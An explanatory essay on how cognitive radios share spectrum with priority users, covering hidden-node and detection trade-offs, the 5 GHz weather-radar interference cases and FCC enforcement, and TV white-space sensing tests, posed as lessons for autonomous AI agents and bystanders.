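# What Spectrum-Sharing Radios Teach About AI Agents and Bystanders

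## How radios share a band and how they harm each other

A cognitive radio observes its surroundings and changes its own frequency, power or timing in response. The idea dates from the late 1990s. Since then, engineers have built radios with some of these abilities, and regulators have let them use frequency bands where another user, such as a weather radar or a television station, has priority. The new users gain capacity that would otherwise be wasted, while radar operators and television viewers usually gain nothing and bear the risk of interference. They are bystanders, people whom an adaptive system can harm but who take no part in its decisions.

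### Idle bands and the radios meant to fill them

For about a century, governments have divided the radio spectrum into bands and licensed most of the valuable ones each to a single user or service. Peha observes in *Sharing Spectrum through Spectrum Policy Reform and Cognitive Radio* that exclusive licences almost eliminate interference. But they also leave most of that spectrum idle when and where the licence-holder is not transmitting. *NeXt generation/dynamic spectrum access/cognitive radio wireless networks* (Akyildiz, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reports that use of assigned spectrum ranges from 15% to 85% depending on the place, and varies widely over time.

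Some spectrum is left empty on purpose. The Radio Spectrum Policy Group's *Report on Cognitive Technologies* (2009), written to advise the European Commission, lists guard bands, which keep neighbouring services apart, and television channels that planners leave unused in one region because a station in the next region broadcasts on them. The rest is empty because fixed shares are given to users whose traffic comes in bursts.

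Joseph Mitola and Gerald Maguire introduced cognitive radio in a 1999 article. Their radio would observe, orient, plan, learn, decide and act in a cycle, in order to work out what its owner needed and find a wireless service to match. Mitola (2000) developed the design in a doctoral thesis whose use cases include renting spectrum in real time. *Defining cognitive radio* (Pawełczak and Prasad, 2010) describes how later researchers and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, narrowed the concept to a radio that looks for unused spectrum. According to the Radio Spectrum Policy Group, engineers had implemented only the observing, deciding and acting steps by 2009.

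### Who has priority, and what counts as harm

The user with priority in a band is the primary user, or incumbent. A secondary user may enter the band only if it does not harm the primary user. In the most common arrangement, the primary user changes nothing and need not know that the secondary user exists, so the secondary user is solely responsible for avoiding harm. CommLawBlog's *Finding the Harm in Harmful Interference* (2009) describes a further tier in US law for unlicensed devices, which may not harm primary users or licensed secondary users and must accept harmful interference from everyone. Engineers generally count these devices as secondary users too. Some bands have no primary user, and all devices in them have equal priority.

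The legal term for the harm a secondary user must avoid is "harmful interference." *Terms and definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations takes its definition from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body for telecommunications. Interference is harmful if it endangers radionavigation or another safety service, or if it "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" any other radio service that operates within the rules. Safety services thus get much stronger protection, because interference that endangers them counts as harmful even if it hasn't interrupted them.

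The definition of harmful interference contains no number. Tenhula and Frank (2025), in *The Untold History of “Harmful Interference”*, trace it to a 1947 conference and find that small groups of technical experts settled the wording with little controversy. Later conferences changed it only slightly, and engineers have complained for years that it is vague. But a number would not settle everything. Peha points out that a television set at the very edge of a station's coverage has no margin to spare, so the slightest extra signal spoils the picture. Any sharing will therefore reduce the broadcaster's coverage. Measurement cannot determine whether the tolerable loss is 10%, 1% or 0.1%, because that depends on a judgement about whose reception matters and how much.

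### Harm happens at the receiver

US law defines interference as an effect of unwanted energy "upon reception". A secondary transmitter, for example, damages the picture on a television set tuned to a broadcast, not the mast that sends it. Whether the transmitter does harm therefore depends on who is receiving nearby, and most of the difficulty in sharing a band arises because the transmitter usually cannot find that out.

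Zhao and Sadler's *Dynamic Spectrum Access* defines exactly when a channel is free for radio A to send to radio B. No primary user within A's interfering range can be receiving on the channel, and no primary user close enough to drown out B can be transmitting on it. B can detect nearby transmitters by measuring the power they radiate. It is much harder for A to detect nearby receivers. A television set, for example, gives off only a faint leakage from its internal oscillator. Researchers have proposed listening for that leakage, but the method works only at short range and takes a long time.

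The usual workaround is to detect primary transmitters and assume that receivers may be anywhere within their range. Suppose a mast serves viewers up to 60 km away and radio A can spoil reception up to 1 km away. A must then stay silent within 61 km of the mast, so it has to detect the mast from further away than any viewer does. A sensing radio therefore has to be more sensitive than the receivers it protects.

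Zhao and Sadler put the same relation into a formula for the greatest power that A may use:

P ≤ η(d − R)^α

Here η is the strongest interference that a primary receiver can tolerate, d is the distance at which A can detect a primary transmitter, R is the distance at which that transmitter's audience can receive it, and α is the rate at which signals fade with distance. If A's detector reaches only as far as the audience does, d equals R and the permitted power is zero. In the example, A may transmit only because of the last kilometre of its detector's 61 km range.

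The method is wasteful because A must also keep quiet where nobody is watching. It also fails for users who only receive, such as radio telescopes, because they transmit nothing that a sensing radio could detect. Satellite signals reach the ground so faintly that ordinary monitoring can show an empty band where a dish is in constant use.

### The hidden node

A building can keep even a sensitive detector from registering a signal. Engineers state signal power in dBm, a logarithmic scale relative to one milliwatt, on which 10 dB less is a tenth of the power and 30 dB less is a thousandth. Suppose a television mast's signal reaches a rooftop aerial at −70 dBm, which is ample for reception. A sensing radio stands at street level 100 metres from the aerial, with an office block between it and the mast. The block removes 30 dB, so the signal reaches the radio at −100 dBm. The radio treats a channel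 as occupied only if it measures more than −90 dBm, so it transmits.

No office block stands between the radio and the aerial. If the radio transmits at 100 milliwatts (20 dBm) and its signal loses about 68 dB over 100 metres of open air, which is roughly right for television frequencies, the signal reaches the aerial at −48 dBm. That is 22 dB above the programme, or about 160 times as strong. The household loses the channel even though the radio followed its rule.

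This is the hidden node problem, in which a sensing radio can harm a transmitter or receiver that it cannot detect. The numbers here are invented, but the geometry is common in towns. Radios can pool their measurements, since one around the corner may have a clear view of the mast, or a base station high on a roof can do the sensing for all of them. The remaining option is to lower the detection threshold, say from −90 dBm to −105 dBm, so that radios detect even a shadowed mast, though this has a drawback.

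### Missed detection and false alarm

A detector can miss a primary user that is present (a missed detection) or report one that is absent (a false alarm). Both errors occur because every receiver picks up noise, and noise alone can by chance produce a higher reading than noise plus a weak signal.

Suppose readings on an empty channel average 0 dB relative to the usual noise level, and a weak primary signal raises the average to 4 dB. In both cases, readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 dB. The radio reports a primary user whenever the reading exceeds its threshold.

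| Threshold | Missed detections in 1,000 checks of an occupied channel | False alarms in 1,000 checks of an empty channel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | 309 | 67 |
| 1 dB | 67 | 309 |
| 0 dB | 23 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 dB to 1 dB cuts missed detections by more than three quarters, but the radio then gives up nearly a third of its real opportunities to transmit. At 0 dB it gives up half of them and still misses the primary user 23 times. Listening longer eases the trade-off only slowly. To find a signal ten times weaker, a detector that only measures energy needs about a hundred times as many samples, while one that knows the signal's exact form needs about ten times as many.

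A missed detection harms the primary user, while a false alarm harms only the secondary user. The manufacturer of the secondary user's radio chooses the detector, so without regulation it has a strong incentive to set the threshold high.

A regulator can respond by capping the probability of a collision with the primary user. Zhao and Sadler note that the cap has to be above zero, because no detector is perfect and a cap of zero would forbid all transmission. A radio that maximises its own traffic under such a cap will cause as many collisions as the cap allows. Zhao and Sadler report that with a cap of 5% and a detector that misses 10% of occupied channels, the radio should transmit on only half of the channels that look free. With a detector that misses only 2%, it should transmit on every channel that looks free and also on about 3% of those it has found to be busy, which raises the collision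 probability to exactly 5%.

### How small signals add up

When unrelated signals from many newcomers reach the same receiver, their powers add, and the sum is called the aggregate interference. The sum of N equal signals is 10 × log₁₀(N) decibels stronger than one signal, so ten signals are 10 dB stronger than one and a hundred are 20 dB stronger.

If a television receiver can tolerate −100 dBm of interference and each secondary device delivers −110 dBm to it, one device uses a tenth of what the receiver can tolerate and would rightly pass a test on its own. Ten such devices reach the limit, and a hundred deliver −90 dBm, ten times the limit, leaving the viewer with no single device to blame. In practice, devices are at different distances from the receiver, and the nearest few usually account for most of the total. The legal definition of interference already allows for joint harm, since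 it covers the effect of "one or a combination of" emissions.

Detection errors accumulate as well. If a hundred radios each independently miss the primary user 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses it on a given occasion is above 99%.

Zhao and Sadler say that the interference constraint ought to apply to all secondary users together. Each radio still needs its own limit, which a regulator could in principle set by dividing the total tolerable interference by the number of devices. But the right limit for each radio depends on where the others are and how much they transmit. A single device does not have that information, and neither does the regulator if the devices are unlicensed, because anyone may buy one and switch it on anywhere.

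### Sharing under a limit and sharing in the gaps

In underlay sharing, secondary users transmit at the same time as the primary user but stay below a power limit, often by spreading a faint signal over a very wide band so that it is lost in the primary receiver's noise. The design assumes the worst case, a primary user that is always active, so an underlay device doesn't need to sense the primary user's transmissions and can't fail by missing one. The power limit does, however, keep its range short. Interference from many devices can also add up, so Goldsmith and Marić, in *Capacity of Cognitive Radio Networks*, require that the collective interference of all the secondary users be small everywhere.

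In overlay sharing, secondary users may transmit with considerable power, but only in the gaps, at times and places where the primary user is not using the channel. They therefore need to know where the gaps are, and the hidden node and the missed detection are mainly overlay problems. Researchers use the term "overlay" differently. Goldsmith and Marić call gap-filling "interweave" and keep "overlay" for a scheme in which the secondary user knows the primary user's message and uses part of its own power to relay it. Zhao and Sadler use "overlay" for gap-filling, and in that sense it describes both Wi-Fi's sharing with weather radar and the use of vacant television channels.

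### Five kinds of protection

The mildest way to keep adaptive radios from doing harm is an etiquette, a fixed rule that every device in a band follows without negotiating. The standard example is listening before transmitting. Peha suggests a stricter version for bands shared among equals, in which a device that has just transmitted for a long time must wait through a longer silence before transmitting again, so that devices no longer benefit from hogging the channel.

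Sensing goes further by requiring the device to recognise a particular primary user and vacate its channel, as 5 GHz Wi-Fi must do for weather radar. With permission, a register or coordinator makes the decision instead of the device. The radio reports its location and uses only the channels it is given. Regulators of the television bands switched from sensing to such registers. Registers can go out of date, so Peha proposes that a device stop transmitting once its copy is too old.

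A limit built into the device is a separate component that blocks any forbidden transmission the rest of the radio attempts, and that a software download cannot alter. Zhao and Sadler describe a version that can approve a request, refuse it, or approve it with constraints such as lower power or a shorter transmission. This design appeals to regulators because they can test this component thoroughly and worry less about the rest of the radio.

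Punishment is an ex post control because it comes after the harm, while the other four controls act ex ante. Peha is doubtful about punishment for unlicensed devices because it is hard to tell that one is breaking the rules and harder to find out which. Regulators have therefore relied on testing products before sale, but testing is also less reliable for adaptive radios. The more a radio's behaviour depends on what it senses, the more situations a laboratory would have to try, and the more likely it is that a fault will first appear in use, near someone else's radar.

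Autonomous AI agents now share websites, servers and other resources with people who never agreed to deal with them. Which of these five kinds of protection would work for such agents, and which depend on features that only radio has?

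## Wi-Fi and weather radar at 5 GHz: a sensing rule that was certified and still failed

The 5 GHz band was the first in which regulators relied on automatic sensing to protect one radio service from another. Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices share parts of the band with military radars and the weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds. Because the radars are the primary users, unlicensed devices must detect radar pulses and leave the channel, a rule called dynamic frequency selection (DFS).

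Much of the public record comes from engineers at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US government's own use of spectrum. They helped write the rule, built the first equipment for testing it, and later investigated why it had failed. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019) is their account of what happened. They are partly judging their own work, and their agency represents the radars' owners, but they are frank about the government's mistakes.

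### What a device has to do

A typical network has one access point and several client devices that it controls. In the United States, only the access point has to detect radar. Before using a channel, it stays silent for 60 seconds and listens for radar pulses. If it detects none, it starts the network and keeps checking for radar in the short gaps between data packets. The detection threshold is −62 dBm, or −64 dBm for devices that radiate 200 milliwatts or more.

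Once the access point detects radar, it has 10 seconds to move itself and all its clients to another channel. During that time the network may transmit for only about 260 milliseconds in total, enough to direct the clients to the new channel. It must then stay off the old channel for 30 minutes and listen for another minute without transmitting before going back. The new channel needs the same one-minute check, unless the access point has already checked it or the channel lies outside the radar bands. Customers may lose their connection during the wait, which gives operators a reason to dislike the rule.

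### Why detecting a radar is a fair guide to harming it

Detecting a television mast gives little information about where the viewers are. Radar is an easier case because a radar sends pulses and receives their echoes through the same antenna. Anything that weakens the radar's signal on its way to a Wi-Fi device, such as distance, a hill or the direction the dish points, weakens the device's signal on the way back by the same amount.

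To set a sensing threshold, engineers had to know how much interference a radar can tolerate. Hardly anyone had published on this tolerance, so NTIA spent several years and roughly a million dollars measuring it. Radars began to lose targets when interference was still 6 dB below the receiver's noise. For a typical radar, that interference level is −118 dBm.

Suppose the radar transmits at one megawatt (90 dBm) and the device at 4 watts (36 dBm). Both signals lose the same amount on the way, so the radar's signal at the device is always 54 dB stronger than the device's signal at the radar. When the device's signal reaches the radar at −118 dBm, just strong enough to do harm, the device receives the radar at −64 dBm, which is the threshold in the rule. By the same arithmetic, a 200-milliwatt device would only need to respond to the radar at −51 dBm, so the −62 dBm threshold for weaker devices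 leaves a margin of about 11 dB. Sanders and colleagues say that negotiation also shaped the final figures.

The reasoning covers only the device that listens for radar. If a hill stands between the access point and the radar, but a client on the far slope has a clear view of the radar, the client can cause interference that the access point cannot predict. This is another example of the hidden node problem. Designers accepted the risk because radar detectors would have made cheap client devices too expensive. Sanders and colleagues know of no case in which this interference has happened.

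### A decade of design

In 1995, Apple and an industry group asked the FCC for unlicensed spectrum at 5 GHz. The next year, NTIA recommended that the new devices monitor their channels and move off any that others were using. The FCC declined, and in 1997 it opened three bands with limits on power and emissions but no requirement to detect radar. NTIA's analysis had assumed that the devices would mostly stay indoors and that military radars would stay on remote bases. By 2000, internet providers wanted to use the devices for outdoor links between hilltops and rooftops, and after September 2001 the military expected to need radars near cities.

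Meanwhile, European regulators had taken up the idea of detecting and avoiding other signals. In 2003 a world radio conference made DFS a condition of using two of the bands, before anyone had tested a prototype. When NTIA tested three manufacturers' prototypes in 2004, the prototypes failed to detect the test radar signals. Federal officials concluded that most of the algorithms under development could detect only the signals listed in the draft test procedure, so they insisted on test signals with randomised features. Manufacturers objected, and accepted the hardest of the new signals only after the Defense Department gave staff with security clearances a classified briefing on its radars.

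The 2004 tests also showed that signal strength alone could not serve as the trigger, presumably because signals from nearby Wi-Fi equipment are strong too. Manufacturers therefore got permission to use algorithms that recognise radar by the pattern of its pulses, such as their length and spacing. This added a second way to fail, because a device could now receive a radar signal far above the threshold and not identify it as radar.

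NTIA ran further tests in its laboratory and at an army range in 2005, and the FCC adopted the final procedure in June 2006. The first certified device followed in August, more than ten years after the first petitions.

### San Juan, March 2009

Terminal Doppler weather radars detect wind shear and microbursts, downdraughts that can push an aircraft into the ground as it lands. A microburst caused a Delta Air Lines crash in 1985 that killed 137 people. By 2010 the radars served 45 major airports. In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that interference was blacking out wedges of several radar displays. The problem was worst in San Juan, Puerto Rico, followed by the New York area. Because the interference looked similar at every site, a joint team of engineers studied San Juan in detail and applied the results to the others.

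In *Case Study*, the first of three reports on the investigation, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2010) traced interference from ten directions. One source was a cruise ship emitting broadband noise, and the other nine were unlicensed 5 GHz devices. Most of these devices were outdoor links that internet providers had mounted on towers and tall buildings, using proprietary protocols rather than ordinary Wi-Fi. In the worst directions the interference was 25 dB above the receiver's noise, more than a thousand times the level at which radars begin to lose targets.

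The devices were close enough to detect the radar. Its signal at their locations was at least 40 dB above the detection threshold, or ten thousand times stronger than necessary. The engineers borrowed one model from a provider, set it up on a roof facing the radar and tuned it to the radar's frequency. It listened for a minute without transmitting, detected nothing and began to transmit. It took three minutes to detect the radar and leave the frequency on the first attempt, and five minutes on the second. When turned sideways, it took 12 minutes, and when facing away, it still had not detected the radar after 15. Indoors, however, another unit of the same model detected the FCC's test pulses immediately every time.

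A second model detected neither the radar nor the test pulses. It had no FCC label, and users could turn DFS off in its menu.

### One pulse spacing in the test, 24 in the radar

*Case Study*, the second report (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2011), examines why a device detected the test signal but missed the radar, using a laboratory comparison and further trials with a spare weather radar in Oklahoma City. The FCC's test included one signal designed specifically to protect these radars, and its pulses were always 1,428 microseconds apart. The real radar uses 24 different spacings, from 518 to 3,066 microseconds, and switches between them as its antenna tilts.

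The engineers played the FCC's signal and copies of the radar's signals to devices from several manufacturers, generally 30 times each. The table shows the share of these transmissions that each of five models detected.

| Model | FCC test signal (1,428 µs) | Radar signal, 518 µs | Radar signal, 838 or 898 µs | Radar signal, 3,066 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer A, Model 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
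| Manufacturer A, Model 3 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Manufacturer A, Model 4 | 100% | 0% | 66% | 43% |
| Manufacturer F, Model 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Manufacturer G, Model 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Models from two more manufacturers also worked. The certification test could not distinguish the device in the first row from the one in the last. Manufacturer A's software probably looked for pulses at or near the spacing used in the test, the same fault federal officials had seen in the 2004 prototypes. The officials had randomised other test signals to prevent this, but the weather radar signal kept its fixed spacing. With new software from the manufacturer, Model 4 detected all the radar signals in the trials, so its hardware had always been capable of detecting them.

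The test also fixed how much time a device spent listening, but Manufacturer A let customers change this by choosing how to divide each frame of time between transmitting and receiving. The FCC tested with 45% of the frame for transmitting, and at that setting Model 2 detected every test burst. With 60% for transmitting, it detected 80% of the bursts. With 75%, the typical setting suggested in the user manual, it detected 40%, and with 95% it detected none. A device had to detect at least 60% of the bursts to pass, so Model 2 would have failed certification at the manual's suggested setting.

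A pass mark of 60% is less lax than it sounds because a radar sweeps past repeatedly. The one in San Juan swept past each point every 20 seconds. If a device has an independent 60% chance of detecting the radar on each sweep, it will miss three sweeps in a row only about 6% of the time. With a 40% chance, the figure is 22%. Repeated sweeps therefore make up for a detector that is unreliable, but they don't help one that cannot recognise the signal at all.

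### Devices that their owners had altered

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the interference to the gap in the test and to tampering by operators.

Manufacturers sold the same product in many countries and let the installer pick the country from a menu. Choosing "USA" switched DFS on. Operators soon learned that choosing a country without DFS rules, such as Brazil, removed the silent minute and stopped the device from changing channels. The FCC required professional installers but did not license them, and people posted instructions for disabling DFS on message boards.

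Other operators replaced the supplied antenna with a high-gain dish to reach customers in canyons and on mountaintops. By the threshold arithmetic, a dish on an access point should improve its reception of the radar as much as it strengthens its transmissions, so the dish alone should not defeat DFS. A dish on a client strengthens its transmissions without improving radar detection, because the client does not listen for radar. In both cases, the FCC had certified the device only with the antennas used in testing.

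In San Juan the team found one illegally imported device, several that operators had modified, and some that seemed to be legal and correctly installed. Sanders and colleagues do not say what share of the interference each cause produced, so it is impossible to tell how much of it either a better test or a locked menu would have prevented.

The FCC stopped certifying new DFS devices for nearly three years while investigators worked on the problem. The halt affected even manufacturers whose products had worked. Sanders and colleagues credit it with much of the industry's later self-policing, since no company wanted another halt.

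### The rocket ranges

A similar gap turned up at Cape Canaveral, where the Air Force tracks rockets with 5 GHz radars. A tracking radar must wait for each echo before it sends the next pulse. To follow a rocket for 500 nautical miles, it can send only about 160 pulses a second, and the Cape's radars nearly always run at that rate. The slowest signal in the DFS test has 326 pulses a second. The radars can also run at 320, 640 and 1,280, and Sanders and colleagues suspect that someone saw the higher rates in a database and assumed that the test covered these radars. Operators at the Cape have tried aiming the radar's main beam at interfering devices to force them off the channel, but none of the devices has changed channels.

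The interference can pull the radar's antenna away from the rocket and towards the device. If safety officers can no longer tell where a rocket would come down, they may have to destroy it, even if it is flying perfectly. Rockets also carry a satellite-navigation beacon, which would have to fail too before this could happen. Sanders and colleagues describe it as a danger, not as something that has happened.

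Air Force reports document interference cases in the low hundreds, from hotels, restaurants, private homes and ships. Cruise ships leaving port often stopped in front of the radars for lifeboat drills with their links to the shore still running. But range staff estimate that only about a tenth of the interference is in the band where DFS is compulsory. The rest is in a neighbouring band that the FCC opened before DFS existed, and the FCC never extended the rule to it. Most of the interference at the Cape is therefore not evidence against sensing, because no rule required the devices causing it to sense radar.

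The cases also show that removing one offender can achieve little. When an operator gave up a channel at the Air Force's request, another soon found it free and moved in. Some devices returned by themselves after a power cut because they restarted on their factory-set channel, and their owners did not notice.

### Fifty-three enforcement actions

Between January 2007 and August 2019 the FCC published 53 enforcement actions connected with DFS, nearly all over interference to airport weather radars. Sanders and colleagues list 17 notices of unauthorised operation, 17 proposed penalties, nine orders to pay, seven settlements, two rulings on requests for reconsideration and one open letter, but don't give the amounts of the fines. Four of the settlements were with equipment makers, including Motorola. Most of the other actions were against small internet providers.

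Twenty-two of the 53 cases on the FCC's list involved companies in Puerto Rico. The FCC ordered one of them, Ayustar, to pay a penalty in January 2010, proposed a new penalty against it in July 2011 and settled with it in November 2013. In August 2019, ten years after the investigation in San Juan, the FCC proposed penalties against three more Puerto Rican providers in one day. The list undercounts violations because the FCC publishes only completed investigations that led to public action.

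Most of the work is finding the device that is causing the interference. In San Juan, the engineers finished their work at the radar by the second day and spent the rest of two weeks looking for devices. The direction of a wedge on the radar display can mislead them. In the Oklahoma City trials, Carroll and colleagues found that one device could produce several wedges, some pointing as much as 180 degrees away from it, and sometimes none in its true direction. Investigators now read the network names that Wi-Fi equipment broadcasts, but the rules do not require a device to broadcast one. To find a device that doesn't, they have to use direction-finding gear and go door to door.

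Interference too weak to leave a visible mark may still corrupt the weather data, and the radar's users would not know to complain.

### Software updates and other assumptions

Sanders and colleagues list seven assumptions on which DFS depends. The one about the threshold has held up best because the physics behind it is nearly always right. Two others, that the test signals were broad enough and that installers would follow the rules, proved false in San Juan. DFS also assumes that an access point can detect radar while it carries traffic, which depends on how much time it spends listening, and that its detector protects the radar from its clients, which depends on the terrain.

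The sixth assumption was that software updates would leave DFS intact. In the laboratory trials, one certified device detected none of the 24 radar signals and none of the FCC test signals the engineers tried, although it must have passed the same test earlier. It had the same model number and FCC identification as the certified version, but newer firmware. The manufacturer had broken the radar detector between the two versions without noticing, and another update repaired it.

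The FCC requires new tests after a major hardware change, such as a new amplifier, but generally not after a firmware change. Updates are frequent, testing is slow and expensive, and the programmers who write the updates usually have no DFS test equipment. Sanders and colleagues see no way to be certain that an update won't cause interference except to release it and wait. NTIA buys devices in shops and tests them without telling the manufacturer, but it can afford only a handful a year. Its laboratory can't afford some professional models, which cost more than $3,000.

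The designers' last assumption, which nobody noticed making, was that letting lawful devices into a radar band would not attract unlawful ones. After DFS arrived, people imported transmitters that had no radar detector and retuned devices from neighbouring bands. Sanders and colleagues note that radios that software can retune became common in the same years, so the illegal devices might have come anyway.

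### The repairs

The FCC has since required manufacturers to lock the country setting on devices sold in the United States and, from 2014, to secure the software of all unlicensed 5 GHz devices against modification. These requirements stop casual offenders, but third parties have distributed firmware that makes compliant devices break the rules.

Two other changes deal with devices that operate near the radar's frequency but not on it. In San Juan, a device tuned 10 MHz away caused a wedge on the radar display, which vanished within minutes when the operator moved the device another 10 MHz away. The FCC now requires devices to detect radar across more of the channel they occupy. It also measures their stray emissions by peak level instead of average, which makes the limit about 10 dB stricter.

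The test signals changed as well. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2012), the last of the three reports, introduced more weather-radar signals for the FCC to use. By 2016 the test for short, regular pulses drew 30 spacings at random, half from a fixed list and half from anywhere between 518 and 3,066 microseconds, so a device could no longer pass by recognising a single spacing. At the end of 2019, however, the test still had no signal as slow as those of the radars at Cape Canaveral, and the FCC did not retest devices after ordinary firmware updates.

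### Lessons for other adaptive systems

Sanders and colleagues draw eleven lessons from this case. Several concern introducing a new way of sharing spectrum. It can take a decade, some of its parameters will remain unknown until the devices exist, early interference is likely, and the rules and technology will need changes after launch. A dedicated test bench helps, but both the bench and later checks for devices sold without certification take time and money. Sanders and colleagues also found no substitute for bringing the engineers together in person. Some designers had thought they had to detect only one model of radar, and they realized their mistake only when they came to the laboratory and saw the pulses.

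Other lessons would apply to any system that has to recognise a bystander and give way. One is that manufacturers tend to build whatever passes the test. Several models that passed the narrow test also detected the real radar, but the FCC couldn't tell from the test results which ones they were. Random test signals make it harder to build for the test alone, but they can't make up for what the testers don't know. The testers choose the range the signals are drawn from, and the radars at Cape Canaveral were outside it.

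Sanders and colleagues also conclude that if users can disable a protection, some will, even when they know they will be fined. An operator who switches off DFS gets a link without interruptions, while air passengers bear the risk. The researchers recommend that manufacturers make tampering as difficult as physically possible, and that regulators search every menu of a device before approving it, which the FCC's laboratory had generally not done.

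Auditing also has to continue for as long as anyone sells the devices, because certification covers only one version of a product, with one antenna and one setting, on the day of the test. The government pays much of the continuing cost, through laboratory checks and field investigations, while manufacturers and internet providers get most of the commercial benefit. Sanders and colleagues think sharing may still be worth it to society, but they want the cost counted from the start.

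They also write that, in hindsight, the first commercial devices should have gone to a few chosen sites close to weather radars, where engineers could have watched for interference and corrected the test before general sale. The field tests that validated the procedure in 2005 had used Defense Department radars at an army range. A trial on a rooftop near an airport would probably have exposed the main fault quickly, since the device in San Juan failed in its first minute. It would not have caught the operators who later chose "Brazil" from the menu, or the update that broke a working detector.

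## Television white spaces: from sensing to asking a database

In November 2008, the FCC adopted rules for unlicensed devices that would use vacant television channels, known as white spaces. The FCC did not trust sensing alone to protect television, so it also required most of the devices to consult a geolocation database, which lists the channels free at a device's location. In September 2010, before any of the devices had gone on general sale, it dropped the sensing requirement and relied on the database.

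### The gaps between stations

A television signal too weak to watch can still interfere with reception of another station. The FCC therefore keeps stations on the same channel far apart, which leaves gaps between their coverage areas where nobody can watch that channel. A full-power station in such a gap would interfere with its neighbours. The FCC's *Second Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) explains that a device with a low antenna and little power has a much shorter range and can operate there without disturbing viewers.

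Internet providers wanted television frequencies for rural broadband because the signals travel far and pass through walls. Cities had far fewer vacant channels to share, and 12 of the 30 largest US cities had no more than two. CommLawCenter's *White Spaces and the FCC*, a commentary by broadcasting lawyers, suggests that "white specks" would be a better name in those cities.

Besides viewers, the bystanders included theatres, churches, sports grounds and news crews, which use wireless microphones on vacant television channels. Each microphone transmits at low power in a small slice of a channel, often for only a few hours, so it is much harder to detect than a television station.

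### What the prototypes detected

The FCC's laboratory first tested two prototypes, which TV Technology's *FCC Defends White Space Tests* identifies as Microsoft's and Philips's. *Initial Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices* (Jones and Phillips, 2007) reports that the Philips prototype reliably detected digital television at −115 dBm on the bench. The Microsoft prototype needed at least −95 dBm, a signal a hundred times as strong. Philips asked the laboratory not to test its prototype in the field.

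Engineers tested the Microsoft prototype in several rooms at four sites where people watched television through an aerial. It reported channels free 58% of the time when the household's own television could show them in digital form. The figure was 85.4% for channels where a digital station's signal should have reached the house but was too weak to watch, and 85.2% for empty channels, so the prototype could not distinguish a weak signal from none. The FCC's *Unlicensed Operation in the TV Broadcast Bands* (2009) adds that the builder later found a fault in the sensing function. These results are therefore poor evidence of what a working sensor could do.

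The second round, in 2008, is more informative. Five companies supplied prototypes. Microsoft's broke down, and the laboratory tested the other four at nine sites in Maryland and Washington. In *Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices Phase II*, Jones, Phillips and colleagues (2008) counted a channel as occupied if the site was within a station's predicted coverage and an ordinary television could show the programme, and as vacant if neither was true. Motorola's prototype appears twice in the table because it could also look up its location in a database.

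| Prototype | Occupied digital channels detected | Occupied analogue channels detected | Vacant channels reported as vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptrum | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| I2R | 94% | 25% | 81% |
| Motorola, sensing only | 90% | not designed to detect them | 64% |
| Motorola, with database | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Philips | 100% | 100% | 15% |

The Philips prototype detected every occupied channel, largely because it reported nearly every channel as occupied. A radio built that way would protect viewers but miss 85% of its opportunities to transmit. The Adaptrum and I2R prototypes found most of the vacant channels, but they also reported as free some channels that people nearby could have been watching.

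The table leaves out the hardest cases, in which the site was within a station's predicted coverage but the test television could not show the station. A neighbour with a better aerial might still receive it. In a church car park in rural Maryland, this was true of 12 digital channels. I2R's prototype detected them in 3 of 48 checks, Motorola's sensor in 13 and the Philips prototype in 42. When the Motorola prototype used its database, it reported them as occupied in all 24 checks, because the lookup did not depend on how much signal reached the car park.

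In the laboratory, a moderate or strong signal on a neighbouring channel made some prototypes 60 to 70 dB less sensitive. A sensor that normally detects a signal of −120 dBm would then need one of at least −60 dBm, which is a million times as powerful. Sensing could also be slow. After a modification during the tests, Adaptrum's prototype took 185 seconds to check one channel, or about an hour and a half for its whole range.

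The laboratory tested two of the prototypes with wireless microphones at a football stadium in Maryland and a theatre in New York. The Philips prototype reported the microphones' channels as occupied whether the microphones were on or off. The I2R prototype reported several of the channels as free while the microphones were transmitting. Jones and colleagues concluded that sensing combined with a database was good enough to authorise, and that devices relying on sensing alone would have to be shown to work later.

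### Where −114 dBm comes from

The 2008 rules required devices to detect television and microphone signals at −114 dBm, a figure that a coalition of technology companies had recommended. Standard planning values for digital television show roughly what it allows for. Natural noise in a television channel 6 MHz wide amounts to −106 dBm. A receiver's own circuits add about 7 dB, and a digital picture needs a signal about 15 dB above the total:

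−106 + 7 + 15 = −84 dBm

The weakest signal that a rooftop aerial can usefully deliver to a television at the edge of coverage is −84 dBm. A sensing threshold of −114 dBm is 30 dB lower, to allow for signal lost to walls and buildings between the mast and the sensing radio. The office block in the earlier hidden-node example weakened the signal by the same amount.

A 30 dB allowance was slightly too small for the worst places. At the nine test sites, Jones and colleagues found that an antenna near the ground received 0 to 34 dB less than a rooftop aerial. A loss of 34 dB would reduce the edge signal to −118 dBm, which a device that obeyed the rule could miss. Broadcasters reported measuring signals below −120 dBm around Washington and Baltimore. After the first tests, TV Technology reported that the FCC's engineering office did not know whether detecting signals down to −114 dBm would protect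 reception.

The threshold was also hard to meet because it is about 15 dB below the noise in an ordinary television receiver. A detector has to look for a known feature of the signal, such as the steady pilot tone in US digital television. Microphones have no common format, and Adaptrum argued that a device could detect them at −114 dBm only if it knew the format and the channel plan in advance.

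Every radio has to use the margin, even one with a clear path to the station. Suppose a station covers a radius of 100 km, and its signal weakens by 3 dB with every further 10 km. A radio in the open can detect the station at −114 dBm up to 200 km from the mast. If the radio can interfere with reception only within 10 km, it needs to stay off the channel only within 110 km of the mast, an area of about 38,000 square kilometres. The sensing rule would keep it off the channel across about 126,000 square kilometres, more than three times as much. These figures are invented, and real terrain would change them, but wherever stations are close together the areas where the radio must stay off overlap, and it may find no free channel.

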